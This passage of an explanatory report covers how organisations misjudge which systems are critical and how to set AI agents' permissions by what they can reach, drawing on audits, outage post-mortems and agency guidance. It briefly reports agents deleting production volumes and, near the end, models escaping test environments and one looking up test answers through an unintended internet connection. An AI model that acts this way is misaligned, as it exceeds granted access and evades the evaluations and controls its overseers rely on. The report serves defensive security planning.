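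The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported that the air traffic division of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had until recently never rated any of its systems as high impact, although many provided services critical to safety. According to *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*, the FAA told managers in August 2017 that it was raising 61 systems to high. Many owners appealed, and 50 of the systems ended up with the higher rating. A higher rating didn't immediately protect a system. A later audit of 45 high-impact systems, summarised in HSToday's *OIG*, found that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 required security controls, or 11.3%.

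The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced the number of systems it labelled "high-value assets" from 34 in 2017 to three in 2024, out of 116. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Management of its High-Value Asset Program* (2026) examined six systems and concluded that three deserved the label but did not have it. The owners agreed about one, which held confidential business information on pesticides and sensitive information on the Department of War's chemicals. The auditors had picked systems that held information relevant to the agency's main goals, so their findings don't show that half of all the EPA's rankings were mistaken.

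MeriTalk (2026) reported a simpler error at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its technology office had rated a system for patient advocates as low risk, although the system stored veterans' personal and medical information. As a result, it had too few controls.

Spotting the mistake in the Veterans Affairs case did not require a map of the network. People sometimes misjudge even c(h), the harm from losing one system alone, which should be the easy part to judge.

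Audits have some of the same bias as breach reports, since auditors tend to look where they expect problems. Auditors may also be less likely to object to a rating that is too cautious. However, the NARA Office of Inspector General, which audits the US National Archives, found system owners using incomplete rating forms or ignoring the federal standard altogether. It warned that this could waste resources on overprotected systems and leave others exposed.

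### Google's deliberate outages

Auditors usually compare a ranking of systems with documents, but engineers can test it more directly by taking a system offline and seeing what else fails. This test reveals dependencies, whereas an arrow in the earlier graphs meant that control of one system gave control of another. For example, a website may stop working when a logging server goes down, even though the logging server has no credential for the website. An intruder looking for data might have no use for that dependency, but an AI agent that deletes the wrong files on the logging server could bring down the website, so the website belongs in the agent's blast radius.

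Programs on different machines at Google use a service called Chubby to coordinate their work, for example by agreeing which of them is in charge of a task. The global version had copies in several regions and hardly ever failed. Other Google teams built services that could not work without it, assuming it would always be available. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages were visible to users.

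To solve this, Google engineers deliberately caused a controlled outage of Chubby in any quarter when it had exceeded its reliability target. A target of 99.99%, for instance, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. Teams that relied on Chubby too heavily then found out soon after they had created the dependency.

The teams misjudged how safe it was to depend on Chubby, rather than whether Chubby was important. As Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies." If a service needs ten others that fail independently and each work 99.9% of the time, it can work at most about 99% of the time. That means about 87 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine for a single dependency.

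### The data centre that Cloudflare never switched off

Cloudflare discovered some of its systems' dependencies only when one of its three main data centres in Oregon lost power on 2 November 2023. It had arranged the three so that the others would take over if one failed. Its network kept carrying customers' traffic, but its control plane, which customers use to change their settings, stopped working. Prince (2023) explained in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that some critical systems had "non-obvious dependencies" on the failed site. Cloudflare restored most of the control plane within about six hours by using backup sites in Europe, but full recovery took more than 40 hours.

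The dependencies were on two services that process logs, which ran only at the failed site. Cloudflare had intentionally left logging out of the shared arrangement because it could tolerate delayed logs. That was sensible for the logs themselves, but other services that Cloudflare expected to survive the loss of a data centre could not run properly without the two log services.

Cloudflare had tested the arrangement several times by taking each of the other two data centres offline, and then both together. It had also taken offline the third site's part of the shared arrangement, but never the whole site. The log services therefore kept running in every test, so engineers could not learn from the results what would happen without those services. Each successful test may have made engineers more confident in a design that still had this weakness.

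Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024) reports that the same site lost power again on 26 March 2024, so engineers could not reasonably have dismissed the first failure as a freak event. Repairing these dependencies did not remove every way for failures to spread. After two later incidents, Cloudflare acknowledged that errors in one part of its network had again affected most of its technology, including the control plane.

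### Uber's critical services and what they relied on

Uber has published the most detailed counts. Its software is made up of about 6,000 small services, ranked in tiers by their importance to the business. For years it kept enough spare computing capacity to run all of them, even test versions, if one of its two regions failed. To save money, it decided to stop the less important services during the worst failures and give their capacity to the critical ones. It first had to check whether the critical services would work without the others.

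Practitioners often could not reliably judge which systems mattered. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that Uber used to find unsafe dependencies between services. One monitored live traffic for services that consistently returned errors when another service failed. The other analysed source code for places where an error in one service could cause another to fail. Together they found 4,155 unsafe dependencies.

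| Service that could fail | Service it relied on | Unsafe dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| One that must always stay on | One that Uber would stop for up to an hour | 1,457 |
| One that Uber would move elsewhere without a break | One that Uber would stop for up to an hour | 2,534 |
| Any of the above or below | One outside production, which Uber would stop until the emergency ended | 164 |

The last row comes closest to what developers assume about test systems. Uber had labelled the services in that row non-production, but other services could fail without them.

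Bansal and colleagues also counted requests between services. In one week of 2025, about 32 trillion of 62 trillion requests went from a more important tier to a less important one. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about three quarters of those requests went to non-production systems. These may receive copies of live traffic for testing, and customers may not notice if a copy is lost. The 4,155 dependencies are better evidence, because in each case the tools had found that a failure could spread to a more important tier.

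Uber's engineers handled some of these dependencies by moving about 200 services into a more protected group, which implies that they had originally ranked those services too low. In other cases they rewrote the important service so that it could keep running without the unimportant one, and this change made the unimportant service's low ranking correct.

New unsafe dependencies continued to appear. Before fully releasing a new version of an important service, Uber now blocks that version's access to less important services for five minutes. Over 45 days, with about 8,000 releases a week, this check caught three new problems. That is a tiny share of releases, partly because Uber's other tools catch most mistakes earlier. A company without any of these checks would have found the problems only when something broke.

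### How small omissions make an inventory unreliable

A developer who wants to know what an agent could reach from a server needs a list of the server's outgoing connections. If there are seven, and the team responsible has a 10% chance of overlooking each one, independently of the rest, the chance that the list is complete is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so the list is more likely than not to have something missing. For a 95% chance of a complete list, the team's chance of overlooking each connection would have to be below 1%.

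How much this matters depends on where the missing connections lead.

| Connections to critical systems, out of seven | Mistake | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | The team misses it and thinks the server is harmless | 10% |
| Three | The team misses all three and thinks the server is harmless | 0.1% |
| Three | The team closes the ones it knows about but leaves at least one open | 27% |

If a server has many dangerous connections, its owner will probably recognise the danger but may well fail to make the server safe. The owner of a server with only one such connection is more likely to miss the danger.

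Longer routes are harder to record because each step may belong to a different team. The earlier route from the documentation server to the customer database has two steps. If two teams each have a 90% chance of recording their step, there is an 81% chance that their combined lists include the whole route. For five steps, the chance is 59%.

Real omissions are probably not independent, because someone who forgets one application from an abandoned project may forget all the others for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the team records either all seven connections or none, the list would be complete 90% of the time and empty the other 10%. A developer who saw the empty list would consider the server safe for an agent.

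The 10% figure is invented, and the nearest thing to a real comparison is the Tennessee Valley Authority's audit. The company had complete records for four of ten systems, but the auditors didn't report how many connections each system had, so their results don't give a rate for individual connections. People can also misjudge items that an inventory lists correctly. Cloudflare's staff, for example, knew about four credentials but wrongly believed they were unused.

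### Why people misjudge their systems

The best-supported explanation is that people rank a system by its purpose or its data and pay less attention to its connections. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, rating meetings produced a signed document listing the types of information in each system. TVA's inspector general could not verify that anyone had considered most of the other factors in the guidance, such as whether the system performed a critical function. Cloudflare's decision about its log services shows what overlooking connections can lead to. Its engineers had considered how a delay would affect the logs but missed how it would affect other services.

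There is also good evidence that a system's connections change after someone labels it. Google's teams added dependencies on Chubby while it was running normally, and Uber still finds new dependencies in software it has already cleaned up. Cloudflare had allowed teams to launch new products without making them independent of a single data centre. In each case, an accurate assessment could have been wrong a year later.

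Regular reviews would help, but a low rating can postpone them. Federal guidance calls for a review at least every three years. The Tennessee Valley Authority had put off reviewing three systems because it had rated them low and wanted to deal with more important ones first. This is a reasonable use of limited staff if the low ratings are right, but a wrong rating delays the review that might correct it. Three systems at one organization are too few to show how common this is.

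Owners may misjudge systems because they see only their own part of the network. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Emergency Response Systems at Risk of Having Inadequate Security Controls* (2021) found that the EPA had rated five emergency response systems without involving key participants, including its chief information security officer and the people responsible for the work the systems supported. At Uber, hundreds of teams release services independently, and Bansal and colleagues wrote that the connections between services are "not always well understood". But the EPA's auditors criticised how the agency had justified its ratings and did not show that including the missing people would have changed them.

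Years without an incident probably mislead people too. Chubby is a clear example from reliability, since teams trusted it because it so rarely failed. For break-ins, the argument is mostly statistical. A server with a 10% chance of a serious intrusion each year has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, and its owner might take those years as proof that it is safe. Even if intruders do seldom get in, the owner can't tell from those years how far an intrusion would spread.

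Incentives are a more speculative explanation. A higher rating means more security controls and therefore more work, which may be one reason so many FAA system owners appealed. They may also have sincerely believed the new ratings were wrong, but the public record doesn't include their arguments.

### Where practitioners are likely to be right

Some of the FAA's system owners may well have been right, since 11 of the 61 systems did not end up with the higher rating. People who run a system often know things that a central security team doesn't, so a team that always overruled them would sometimes be wrong. For example, they may know whether staff could do the same work by hand for a week, or whether a database that looks important is an old copy.

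Most low rankings may also be correct. Uber promoted about 200 services, equal to about 7% of the roughly 2,700 in its bottom three production tiers. The true share of misjudged services was probably higher, because engineers fixed many dependencies without changing a ranking, but these figures don't suggest that the tiers were meaningless. The EPA would have classified about 97% of its 113 systems without the high-value label correctly if the three that auditors identified were the only mistakes. However, the auditors looked at only six systems and suspected that the agency had misjudged considerably more.

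The disagreement in the CVSS study is also less worrying than consistent underestimation would be. When people err in both directions, a group can correct some of the errors by comparing answers, and most companies already have colleagues review at least some scores. Discussion helps less when the list of a system's connections is incomplete, because everyone may be relying on that same list.

The studies and audits described here all measure something slightly different from the judgement a developer makes before giving an agent wide permissions, so they can't provide an error rate for it. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose machines at random, ask each owner to name the most valuable system that someone controlling the machine could reach, and compare the answers with a map of the network.

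Owners might do better on such a test than their labels suggest, because labels are usually assigned to answer a different question. Cloudflare's engineers had correctly judged that customers could wait for their logs. If someone had asked them which services would stop working without the log system, they might have found the dependencies, or at least realised that they needed to switch the system off to find out.

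## Setting agent permissions by consequence

Companies can match an agent's freedom to the harm it could do. If the worst outcome is an afternoon spent restoring manuals, the agent can work alone. If it is the loss of a customer database, the agent may need a person's approval before it changes anything, or may get no access at all. To apply this principle, someone has to decide how bad the worst outcome is. Organisations made that decision about ordinary systems long before they had agents, and two of their established methods produce different results for the documentation server.

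### Rating a system by the data it holds

US federal agencies base the ratings discussed in the previous section on NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. An agency lists the types of information on a system and rates the harm that could follow if someone disclosed each type (a loss of confidentiality), altered or destroyed it (integrity), or interrupted access to it (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high. A low rating means the agency could still carry out its main functions, though noticeably less well, while a high rating means it could be unable to carry out at least one of them.

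For each kind of harm, the system then takes the highest rating of any information it holds. NIST illustrates this with a power plant's control system, which contains both sensor readings and routine office records.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High |
| Office records | Low | Low | Low |
| System, by the formula | Low | High | High |
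| System, after the managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raised the confidentiality rating because an outsider could learn how the control system worked, a danger that neither type of data covered.

A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), combines the three ratings into an overall level by taking the highest, so the power plant's system is high-impact. It takes the highest because the three kinds of harm are connected, and a failure in one usually affects the others. The overall level determines which set of security controls the agency starts from.

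The FIPS 199 formula resembles C(h), the worst harm possible through a system, because both take a maximum. But the FIPS 199 maximum covers only the data on one system, while C(h) covers every system within reach. The difference matters most for credentials. According to NIST, an agency must protect password files and keys as carefully as the most sensitive user information on the same system. The most sensitive user information on the documentation server is the manuals, so a token stored there that opens the build server would need only as much protection as the manuals.

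An agency could avoid this result by treating both servers as one system, or by raising the rating as the plant's managers did. But both steps depend on someone noticing the connection, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's records of connections were often incomplete. NIST recognised that running programs might deserve their own ratings, but left them out "in the interest of simplification".

### Rating a system by what it can control

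Microsoft's tier model starts from control. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* divides administrators by the resources they manage, so that an account for repairing employees' workstations can't also run the company's login system. The model has three levels:

- **Tier 0** is the system that decides who can log in to what, together with everything that controls it.
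- **Tier 1** is servers and business applications.
- **Tier 2** is employees' workstations.

Tier 0 of UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* includes any account or other asset with "direct or indirect" administrative control. Because indirect control counts, a machine used only to store manuals belongs in tier 0 if it controls another machine that controls the login system. This follows from Microsoft's rule that anything a system depends on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself.

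Microsoft allows an exception to the rule for employees doing ordinary work on personal devices that the company doesn't manage, because the information at stake is usually less valuable. The exception doesn't cover people with privileged access, so a company following the rule would not have let LastPass's senior engineer open a vault of backup keys on a home computer.

The university's tiers cover only administrative accounts, which would leave out an agent running under an ordinary employee's account. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* describes a newer, broader model that replaces the tiers with three planes, for controlling access, managing systems, and the business's data and applications. It lists AI agents among the users whose access a company must govern, whether they act for a person or under their own identity. But Microsoft presents the model as a shared way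 of thinking rather than a guide to implementation, so a developer can't use it to look up how much an agent may do alone.

### What current guidance for agents ranks

Singapore's government has published more specific advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists five factors that affect how much harm an agent could do:

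- how much error the task can tolerate
- whether the agent can access sensitive data
- whether it can access external systems
- whether it can change data or only read it, and how many tools it has
- whether its changes are easy to reverse

The likelihood of harm also depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work.

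An assessor could easily give the documentation agent a low score on the first list, because errors in manuals are tolerable, the manuals aren't secret, and staff can restore them. The score rises if "can access" includes anything the agent could reach with a token it finds, but the assessor has to think of that. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data could move through all of an agent's workflows, and it counts damage to connected systems among the main risks, but it doesn't say how to combine a chain of connections into one rating.

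Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA revised the framework on 20 May, adding case studies and advice on third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

The guidance that CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies released on 1 May starts from the task, as described in the first section, then adjusts the approval to the stakes of each action. The agencies recommend that several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. They want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. In one of their invented examples of how that could happen, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool attached to an agent that sorts support tickets, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

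Both documents refer readers to a list of threats to agents from OWASP, a community of software security specialists. The list helps identify what could go wrong, but it doesn't rank systems. For the surrounding defences, the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network.

| Scheme | What mainly determines the rating | How it treats connections |
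|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and 200 | Data on the system | The formula leaves them out |
| Microsoft's tier model | What an account or machine can control | It counts direct and indirect control |
| Singapore's framework | The task, the agent's access and the kind of action | It names them as a risk, without a rule for chains |
| The national cyber agencies' guidance | The task and the stakes of each action | It recommends separating systems and limiting access |

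Only Microsoft's model makes reach the basis of the rating, and Microsoft designed it for administrators. The two sets of agent guidance deal with reach mainly by advising companies to restrict it. The advice is sensible, but a company that has not yet followed it could still place an agent in the wrong tier.

IMDA also advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This prevents some abuses, but a senior engineer could still give an agent very broad authority. IMDA's other advice, to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, would do more to protect the documentation server.

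### A worked example of expected loss

The documentation server can also show how much a connection costs. In this version, the server holds a token for the company's package registry, which supplies software to production. Losing the documentation server alone would cost 1 unit, losing the registry would cost 20, and losing production would cost 1,000. Suppose that trouble on the server has a 0.3 chance of spreading to the registry, and that trouble there has a 0.5 chance of spreading to production. The expected loss from one incident on the documentation server is:

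1 + (0.3 × 20) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000) = 1 + 6 + 150 = 157

Production accounts for about 96% of the expected loss, although the incident has only a 15% chance of reaching production. If an administrator removes the token and there is no other route to production, the expected loss falls to 1.

The company could respond in other ways:

| Change | Expected loss per incident |
|---|---|
| None | 157 |
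| Have a person review the agent's actions and stop nine in ten incidents | 15.7 |
| Use a separate registry for production | 7 |
| Remove the token | 1 |

Even with a very good reviewer, who catches nine incidents in ten, the expected loss is almost 16 times what it would be if the administrator removed the token and used no reviewer. The administrator also has to remove the token only once, while review is ongoing work.

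All these figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the two probabilities. But the conclusion doesn't require much precision. If both probabilities were ten times lower, the expected loss would be 3.1, still three times the estimate based on the manuals alone. Removing an unnecessary token would be worthwhile in either case because it takes so little effort.

When a connection has to stay, the probabilities matter more. A server with a 0.1% chance of leading to production has an expected loss of 2, while one with a 50% chance of leading only to the registry has an expected loss of 11. C(h) ignores probability, so it would rank the first server far above the second. A company might prefer that ranking if it could not survive losing production.

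### Three rules applied to the reported cases

The table roughly compares how three rules for choosing a tier would have handled the reported incidents: by a system's label, by the data it holds, and by what someone could reach from it. A rule catches a case if, before the incident, it would have put the system or agent in a strict tier based on facts the owner could have found out.

| Case | By label | By data held | By reach |
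|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test account | No | Probably not | Yes |
| LastPass's development environment | No | No | Only if the map combined separate secrets |
| MITRE's research network | Probably not | Probably | Probably, because of its own data |
| Drift's chat agent | No | Only if customers had searched their support tickets | Partly |
| Replit's agent | No | Yes, if the owner knew the data was live | Yes, on the same condition |
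| PocketOS's agent | No | No | Only if someone had checked what the token could do |
| OpenAI's package server | Probably not | No | Partly |
| Hugging Face's data workers | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Labels do worst, partly because wrong labels made several of these incidents well known. Labels can work when the danger is obvious, as with the agent that deleted a TV show's edit.

Rating by data works better when the valuable information is on the system itself. If MITRE's network did host development work for the US military, that was enough to show its importance without a map of its connections. The rule fails when the system holds a credential instead of the valuable data, as at PocketOS. A company could partly fix this by rating a credential as sensitive as whatever it opens, but it would then be rating by reach.

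Rating by reach works best, though some of its successes depend on details that were hard to find, such as everything PocketOS's token could do. It works only partly for Drift, because customers could not see how Salesloft protected its tokens, and for OpenAI's package server, because OpenAI did not yet know about the server's flaws.

A strict tier would also not have prevented every loss. At Drift, for example, the intruder's requests would have bypassed any approval prompt.

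The third rule benefits from hindsight, because investigators have already identified the one connection that mattered in each case. An owner would have had to pick it out from many others beforehand. At Microsoft, the test application was one of several hundred thousand unused applications. Most of the cases also became public because the harm spread, so a rule based on counting the ways harm can spread was likely to do well on them.

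The table also can't show false alarms. A rule that put every system in the top tier would have caught all eight cases, but it would be useless. Cloudflare's app marketplace is one of the few published examples of a system that rating by reach would have correctly rated low, because the intruder had a working credential there and could get no further. To compare the rules fairly, researchers would need many more such systems, including ones that no intruder ever touched.

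### When almost everything reaches something critical

If a company counts everything that can be reached from each system, most of its systems may end up in the top tier. In the network that Dunagan and colleagues mapped, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines from almost every machine sampled. If one machine in 1,000 held something critical, and these were randomly distributed, an intruder who could reach 1,000 machines would have about a 63% chance of reaching at least one of them. When an agent needs approval almost everywhere, its developer can't tell from the tiers where to be careful.

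Control loops make this worse. Microsoft acknowledges that most large organisations have many thousands of control relationships, some of which form loops. If the documentation server and the build server control each other, anything within reach of one is within reach of the other, so C(h) is the same for both. Every system in a loop that includes a critical system therefore gets the highest rating.

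The usual reply is that companies should remove connections instead of raising tiers. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* tells companies to prevent lower planes from controlling higher ones. On this view, a documentation server that controls production is a fault to repair. Putting the server in the top tier would also satisfy the rule on dependencies, but staff would then have to protect its manuals as carefully as the customer database.

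Evidence from large networks is encouraging. Dunagan and colleagues found that a few repairs could protect many machines, and Uber removed unsafe dependencies without raising every ranking.

Some connections have to stay, however. A build server has to change production to release software, and a backup system has to read whatever it backs up. These systems belong in the top tier, and a company that has removed the unnecessary connections should have fewer of them to watch. But SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) argues that a company can't isolate its critical assets until it has identified them, and that administrators have had to build their systems with "late guidance and bad visibility".

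Strict separation can also become too much work. According to The Hacker News' *Starting from ground 0* (2025), Microsoft abandoned ESAE, an earlier and stricter design, because it was too complex and could not cover every administrative task. Microsoft warns that people work around security measures that are too strict. A developer who can't get a narrow token for an agent within a reasonable time may give the agent their own token, which would leave the company worse off than if it had allowed a slightly broader one.

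### Approval requests and tired reviewers

An approval requirement is only useful if the person approving pays attention. People who have accepted hundreds of harmless requests may stop looking for the harmful one, as can happen with Claude Code's permission prompts. IMDA calls this automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially if it has been reliable. It also accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a company has many.

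Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one of them is harmful every ten working days. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request will spend more than three hours a day on them, and only one in 2,000 will be harmful. If the company requires approval only for irreversible actions and attempts to use a new credential, the reviewer might see five requests a day and could spend five minutes on each in under half an hour. As long as the harmful request is among them, it is now one in 50, and the reviewer is more likely to notice it.

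These figures are also invented, but the guidance supports the same approach. IMDA recommends approval at significant checkpoints, automated monitoring, and regular audits of whether the reviewers are still effective. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having a second agent check new tasks against the company's policy before the first agent carries them out. That could reduce the number of requests people see, but both agents may make the same mistake, particularly if they have the same wrong information about which systems are connected.

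Reviewers can also misjudge what an action will affect. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, which helps busy reviewers, but a short request to delete a storage volume may leave out that production uses it. PocketOS's agent treated the volume it deleted as a staging volume, and might have described it that way to a reviewer. A useful request would have to include the volume's contents and whatever depends on it, taken from a source other than the agent.

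Two other measures need less human attention. A company can remove a permission, so there is nothing to approve. It can also make an action reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay on deletions. A delay can't undo a disclosure, though, so actions that send data outside the company still need a person's approval or a block.

### Working with an incomplete map

No company can count on a complete map of its connections, since even the specialists who built the Zero Energy test network missed a connection. A map also goes out of date. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, the company evaluated the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents later came to rely on that agent. The agencies recommend checking permissions at each use.

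If nobody has examined what an agent could reach from a server, the company can start the agent with narrow permissions and widen them as it learns more. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends refusing access to any agent or key not on a trusted register, introducing agents in phases, and having them stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. The last measure depends on the agent recognising that it is uncertain, which PocketOS's agent did not, so a company would do better to enforce the limit through permissions.

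Caution slows developers down. In Powell's network most systems led to few others, so a developer there would often have waited for an examination that found nothing. The delay is easier to accept if the examination is quick, as it may be for a single server. Somebody can list the credentials stored on the server and check what each one can do, which would have been enough at PocketOS.

Another reply is to test isolation instead of assuming it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models escaping test environments at several AI companies. In one of three cases at Anthropic, the break-in went undetected for months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up answers instead of solving the problem, using an internet connection its testers had not intended it to have. Several of these escapes began with an unintended opening, such as a configuration error, that a test from inside the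 environment might have found.

SpecterOps argues that access rules in general work only if a company can check technically that it has followed them. The firm sells software for doing this, but its argument fits the evidence. Even repeated tests can miss something, as Cloudflare's data centre tests did. A test of an agent's isolation is likely to miss something too if the testers use their own accounts or try only the routes they already know about. They would learn more by using the agent's own credentials, from the machine where it will run.

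Even a good test can miss a route. Suppose nobody has found a token on the documentation server, but there is a 30% chance that an unrecorded route to the registry exists, and trouble on the server would always spread along it. With the same losses as before and the same 0.5 chance of spreading from the registry to production, the expected loss is again 157. If a test would find such a route 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 8%, and the expected loss to about 42. The company could then reasonably give the agent more freedom than before, but less than if only the manuals were at risk. It would also need to repeat the test whenever someone stored a new credential on the server.
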